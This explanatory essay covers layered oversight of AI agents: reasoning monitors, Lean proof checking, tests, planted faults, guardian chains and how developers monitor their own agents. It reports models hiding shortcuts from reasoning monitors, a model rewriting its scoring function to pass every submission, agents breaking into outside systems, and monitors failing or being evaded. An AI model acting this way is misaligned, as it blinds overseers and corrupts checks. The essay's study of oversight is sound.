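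Supporters of monitoring can fairly reply that the monitor did no harm until it became part of the training. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which leaves developers free to read it. But it is difficult to keep monitoring fully separate from training. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, finds open talk of cheating in nine of them and releases the tenth. The developer hasn't penalised the model's reasoning, but may have picked the one version that cheats without mentioning it. This selection becomes stronger the more often developers retrain a model until the monitor stops flagging it.

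More monitors that read only the model's reasoning would not have helped in Google's case, because they would all have relied on the same incomplete account. The rise in shortcuts showed up in the solutions.

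## What can the last layer rest on?

Google could tell that its model was hiding shortcuts because it could compare the reasoning with the solutions. A top layer also needs outside evidence, since nothing above it checks its verdicts. That evidence can come from a mechanical checker, people who judge a sample of cases, or planted faults. Each can establish something definite, but usually less than a company wants to know.

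### What a proof checker establishes

Lean checks proofs written in its own formal language. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. It makes no difference who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds, so a company can accept a proof from a model it doesn't trust. Lean could have a bug, but the part that has to be correct is small and rarely changes, so people can examine it carefully once.

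A proof checker does not check whether the statement being proved is the one people intended. Suppose a company wants a proof that its billing software never refunds more than a customer paid. An engineer writes this as "paid − refunded ≥ 0" and declares both amounts to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 20 − 50 equals 0, and the statement is true whatever the software does. Lean would accept a proof of it, but the proof would not show that refunds stay within what customers paid. Reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading a proof, so the checker greatly reduces what people have to judge, but someone still has to judge the statement.

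A similar gap appears when a formal checker supports the oversight of ordinary prose. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used Lean to label training data for a model that checks proofs written in everyday mathematical language:

1. A Claude model writes a proof as numbered sentences and pairs each sentence with a formal step. It gets no feedback from Lean, so its genuine mistakes stay in.
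2. Lean checks the formal steps. Sentences before the first failure count as correct, and that sentence and all later ones count as incorrect.
3. A second model call reads Lean's output. If every step passed, it checks that the sentences and the formal steps express the same mathematics. If one failed, it decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the formal syntax, which it gets one attempt to repair.

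This produced 10,634 labelled proofs without human labelling. Lean's acceptance was much more informative than its rejection. When another model, Claude Opus 5, audited 99 proofs without seeing their labels, it disputed only 1 of the 52 labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Often the mathematics seemed sound and only the formal version had failed, for example because the first model applied a rewriting rule in the wrong direction. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the kinds of failure where this was most common. In the two largest kinds they kept, the auditor still judged 26 of 60 flagged steps to be sound.

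The labels therefore depend on a model to match the prose to the formal steps and to interpret the failures, and the auditor was a model too. Still, a small verifier trained on these labels beat the same model trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks. But Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a model alone, so they can't say how much of the gain came from Lean. Four leading commercial models all disagreed with the label on 26 of the 200 proofs set aside for testing. The models may make the same mistakes, or some of the labels may be wrong, and asking a fifth model wouldn't settle it.

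### What a test establishes

An executable test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Unlike a formal proof about a model of the software, it checks the real program, including the database and libraries that a proof might leave out. But it covers only the inputs it tries. If the missing null check affects one customer in 1,000, a test on 100 random customers misses it 90% of the time. The company would need to test about 3,000 customers to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

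Tests, like proofs, can fail to capture what the code is intended to do. If the coding agent assumes that every customer has a record, it will probably write tests in which every customer has one. A test is also an outside check only if the agent can't change it. In the case that all of Hall and Thompson's auditors flagged, the model had rewritten the scoring function to pass every submission.

### People judging a sample

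No checker can decide whether a report is helpful or whether an agent's behaviour was deceptive. People can, but they can't review every case, so they have to sample. If they examine 300 randomly chosen verdicts and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the layer is wrong less than 1% of the time. That is enough to rely on the layer for everyday bugs, but not where one mistake in 10,000 could be a disaster. The estimate also assumes that the people can recognise mistakes and are not too tired to look for them.

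A sample can also go out of date. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz discusses systems that search for documents and write answers from them, and argues that these systems and the language-model judges that grade them drift together. Researchers validate a judge by showing that it ranks a set of existing systems much as people do. Developers then build the same kind of judge into new systems, for instance to reorder search results, and people do find the answers better. But the judge is now grading systems optimised to score well with it, and nobody has validated it on those systems.

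The billing example shows how a real improvement can ruin a measurement. Suppose, as before, that the coding agent writes 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, and that the reviewer misses 10% of the faults. The company now lets the agent consult the reviewer before submitting changes, and the agent fixes the 45 faults that the reviewer finds. Customers are much better off, but the five remaining faults are the ones that the reviewer misses. If the reviewer gives the same verdicts again, the official review finds no faults, and the reviewer's miss rate on submitted work rises from 10% to 100%. The review would also find no faults if a worse coding agent left 20 that the reviewer misses.

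Dietz sets four conditions for relying on a judge:

- The judge is independent of the systems it grades.
- It answers narrow questions that people can inspect.
- It works from material written by people that a model couldn't have guessed.
- People audit it again in every cycle, using current systems.

The condition of independence weakens as judges become more widely used. Using several judges or varying their instructions doesn't restore it for long, because developers can build those methods into their systems too. Dietz therefore wants fresh human judgements every time, arguing that developers can't build a person into a system in the same way.

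Dietz argues that the drift happens but doesn't measure how fast. The claim about people is also less secure than it first appears, because developers already train models to approximate human judgement by predicting human ratings. Dietz concedes that people find it increasingly hard to write material that models can't guess. But new human judgements, unlike old ones, can reveal where an approximation has gone wrong. On this view, the mathematicians' scores used to train DeepSeek's meta-verifier would need renewing as the proof writer improves.

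### Giving the monitor a reason to look

People who monitor others may not bother to look. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, the economist Rahman (2010) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. Ann has no time to repeat the count. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. If she pays the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but no reason to count either.

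In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can be sure of his pay only by counting. Ann doesn't need anyone to check Bob's report, because she already knows the answer to what Rahman calls a "trick question".

Suppose counting costs Bob $10 worth of effort and Ann takes money on one night in ten. If he always reports "no mismatch", he is right 90% of the time without counting. With a single wage for correct reports, Ann would have to pay over $100 a night to make counting worthwhile. A more formal example in Rahman's paper suggests a cheaper scheme, which divides the cost of effort by the probability of each kind of night:

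| How often Ann takes money | Pay for correctly reporting a mismatch | Pay for correctly reporting none | Average pay if Bob counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 night in 2 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| 1 night in 10 | $100 | $11.11 | $20 |
| 1 night in 100 | $1,000 | $10.10 | $20 |

At these rates Bob earns $20 on average if he counts, or $10 after allowing for his effort. If he gives the same report every night without counting, he also averages $10. The two options are equally good for him, so paying slightly more for both kinds of correct report makes counting the better choice. Testing less often disturbs the till less but requires a larger prize for catching a test.

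Under this scheme, Bob loses his pay if he reports a waiter's theft on a night when Ann took nothing. He will still report it if he can't tell a theft from a test and thinks a test is likely enough. At the rates for one night in ten, he does better by reporting as long as Ann caused at least one mismatch in ten. A developer who copied the scheme too literally would penalise a reviewer for finding a real fault in a change where nobody had planted one. Someone should examine such reports before counting them as false alarms.

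Ann might also cheat by lying about whether she took the money. Rahman's main model assumes her actions can be verified. In another version, with one monitor and two workers, all payments pass between those three, so the owner saves nothing by lying and nobody has to monitor her.

A regress could still arise if Bob found a shortcut that Ann couldn't detect, then a shortcut for the shortcut, and so on. Rahman argues that an undetectable shortcut does no harm. If Bob's reports have the same statistical pattern as honest reports whatever the workers do, they are just as useful for catching the workers, so Ann can allow the shortcut. When there are finitely many ways to behave, at least one has no profitable and undetectable alternative. But matching honest reports whatever the workers do is a strict condition. A reviewer that recognises planted faults but overlooks real ones doesn't meet it,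 because its reports would differ from an honest reviewer's when a real fault occurred.

Airport security staff already face tests of this kind, in which their X-ray screens show images of bombs that aren't there. Rahman accepts that the method fails if the worker tells the monitor which cases are tests.

### Guardians in a circle

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed doing without a top guardian by arranging three guardians in a circle. B monitors A, C monitors how well B monitors A, and A monitors how well C monitors B. In the billing example, the coding agent would check the second reviewer's work.

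The obvious danger is that B is supposed to watch A, but C has a hold over B and A has a hold over C, so all three may do best by leaving one another alone. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) studies this danger in a line of guardians who have no ethical motives and can bargain with their neighbours. For example, a guardian who faces a $100 fine could offer the next one $50 to keep quiet, which leaves both better off. Strulovici finds that unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited, the answer to who will guard the guardians is "no one".

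Guardians that check one another in a circle have no evidence from outside it, even if they are all honest. If three reviewers all believe that every customer has a record, they will approve one another's work even if that belief is wrong. Kennedy's meta-levels, which also monitored each other, relied on a safe training environment to learn what normal behaviour looked like.

### Do these incentives apply to trained models?

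The principle of rewarding accuracy rather than a particular verdict applies directly here. A reviewer rewarded in training for every fault it reports will learn to report too many, as Bob would. For a proof with both sound and faulty steps, part of LeanPRM's reward is the share of sound steps the verifier recognises multiplied by the share of faulty steps it recognises, so a verifier that gives every step the same label gets zero for that part.

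The incentive to save effort carries over to models only partly. A model has no other use for its time, but developers often penalise long outputs, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful check. The effect of larger payments may not carry over at all. For each proof, LeanPRM's training method compares eight responses and rescales their rewards within that group, so multiplying every reward for a rare kind of case by ten would make almost no difference. A developer would do better to plant faults more often, which does little harm in training because no customer is waiting for the work.

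Bob and an AI reviewer differ most in why they check. Bob counts tonight because he may lose tonight's pay. A deployed reviewer usually has nothing to lose, and is careful only if training has made it so. That training may not extend to faults unlike the planted ones or to situations the reviewer can distinguish from a test.

Strulovici's assumptions also fit models imperfectly. Most models have no money for bribes, but two copies of one model can excuse the same behaviour without making a deal. Training may give a model a disposition to be honest, which Strulovici assumes guardians lack, but a company can't count on it in a part of the system that it has reason to distrust.

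### Should any level be final?

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski questions the search for a level that can safely be last. Demski proposes systems that learn normativity, meaning how people think things ought to be done, by accepting feedback at every level, including feedback about how to interpret feedback. These systems would also carry lessons from one level to another.

Suppose an engineer tells the code reviewer that a warning was wrong. The engineer then explains that the reviewer relied too much on the coding agent's comments, and later that it should give less weight to complaints from whoever wrote the code under review. The first correction is about a verdict, the second about how the reviewer reaches verdicts, and the third about how it learns from people. From the last two, the reviewer could learn to be careful with anyone's account of their own work, and it could then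 apply that lesson at a fourth level, where it had received no feedback.

The stopping point then depends on how much the machine has learned, not on reaching a particular level. In Demski's view, human standards are not perfectly defined, so no amount of teaching could make a machine certain of them. People can stop giving explicit feedback once the machine's uncertainty about what they would want roughly matches their own. Demski expects most of the learning to happen at a few levels, so the approach doesn't require endless teaching.

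This is attractive because no single level has to be perfect. If the designer gave the top layer a bad rule, later feedback could correct it. That is impossible in a system like Davis's, which has nothing above its highest set of rules. It is also closer to how people learn standards from each other, since nobody starts with a final rule for interpreting advice.

The proposal doesn't specify how to settle conflicts between feedback at different levels or how to interpret the first piece of feedback, and a working system would need to do both. A bad lesson that spreads across levels could do more damage than one confined to a single level. It also isn't clear how to tell when the machine's uncertainty matches ours. Demski acknowledges that an exact account of this would require a perfect definition of human standards, which people don't have. In practice, developers would probably have to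 compare the system's judgements with people's on a sample of new cases, which again relies on an outside check. And when the reviewer has to approve a change by a deadline, some verdict has to be final for that decision, even if feedback later revises the rule behind it.

### How developers oversee their own agents

In late 2026, the usual way to monitor a leading model is to have another leading model read its actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation.

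OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports four automated layers for monitoring agents inside the company, followed by a human response:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are typically small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.
- Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.

OpenAI tests these monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and uses red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents work like problems with known answers, and simulated attacks like planted faults. The audits matter because they cover the agents' real work. But if each layer examines only what the layer below escalates, the four layers will be better at removing false alarms than at finding what the lowest layer missed.

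Anthropic used fewer stages for a large search after its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. It flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Finding the four known cases is a useful but small test, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

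Anthropic ran the larger search because the AI agent it had relied on in July to collect the relevant transcripts had missed some, including one that contained the fourth incident. Another layer reviewing the original set would not have found that incident. Staff discovered the omission in August because they had to prepare a complete set of transcripts for METR, an outside organization.

For routine internal use of its models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes after-the-fact automated monitoring, evaluations of that monitoring, and reviews of code changes. The report also includes Claude's own review of the company's risk assessment. Claude's review can supply a second opinion, but it isn't an outside check on whether Claude is trustworthy.

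*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside the companies. The post, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes placing independent evaluators inside a developer to test its claims about monitoring, including that monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Outside evaluators have less reason to overlook a problem, but they would still need good test cases, which are hard to make. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how testers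 generated the cases.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitoring can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. But the primer warns that many of the techniques are new, their effectiveness and limits are "poorly understood", and some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

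AISI's researchers tracked the properties that make monitoring possible while testing leading models before release. They report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of these properties are already weakening, some faster than they expected. A monitor that passed its tests on one model may therefore do worse on the next, so developers need to repeat the tests for every new model they deploy.
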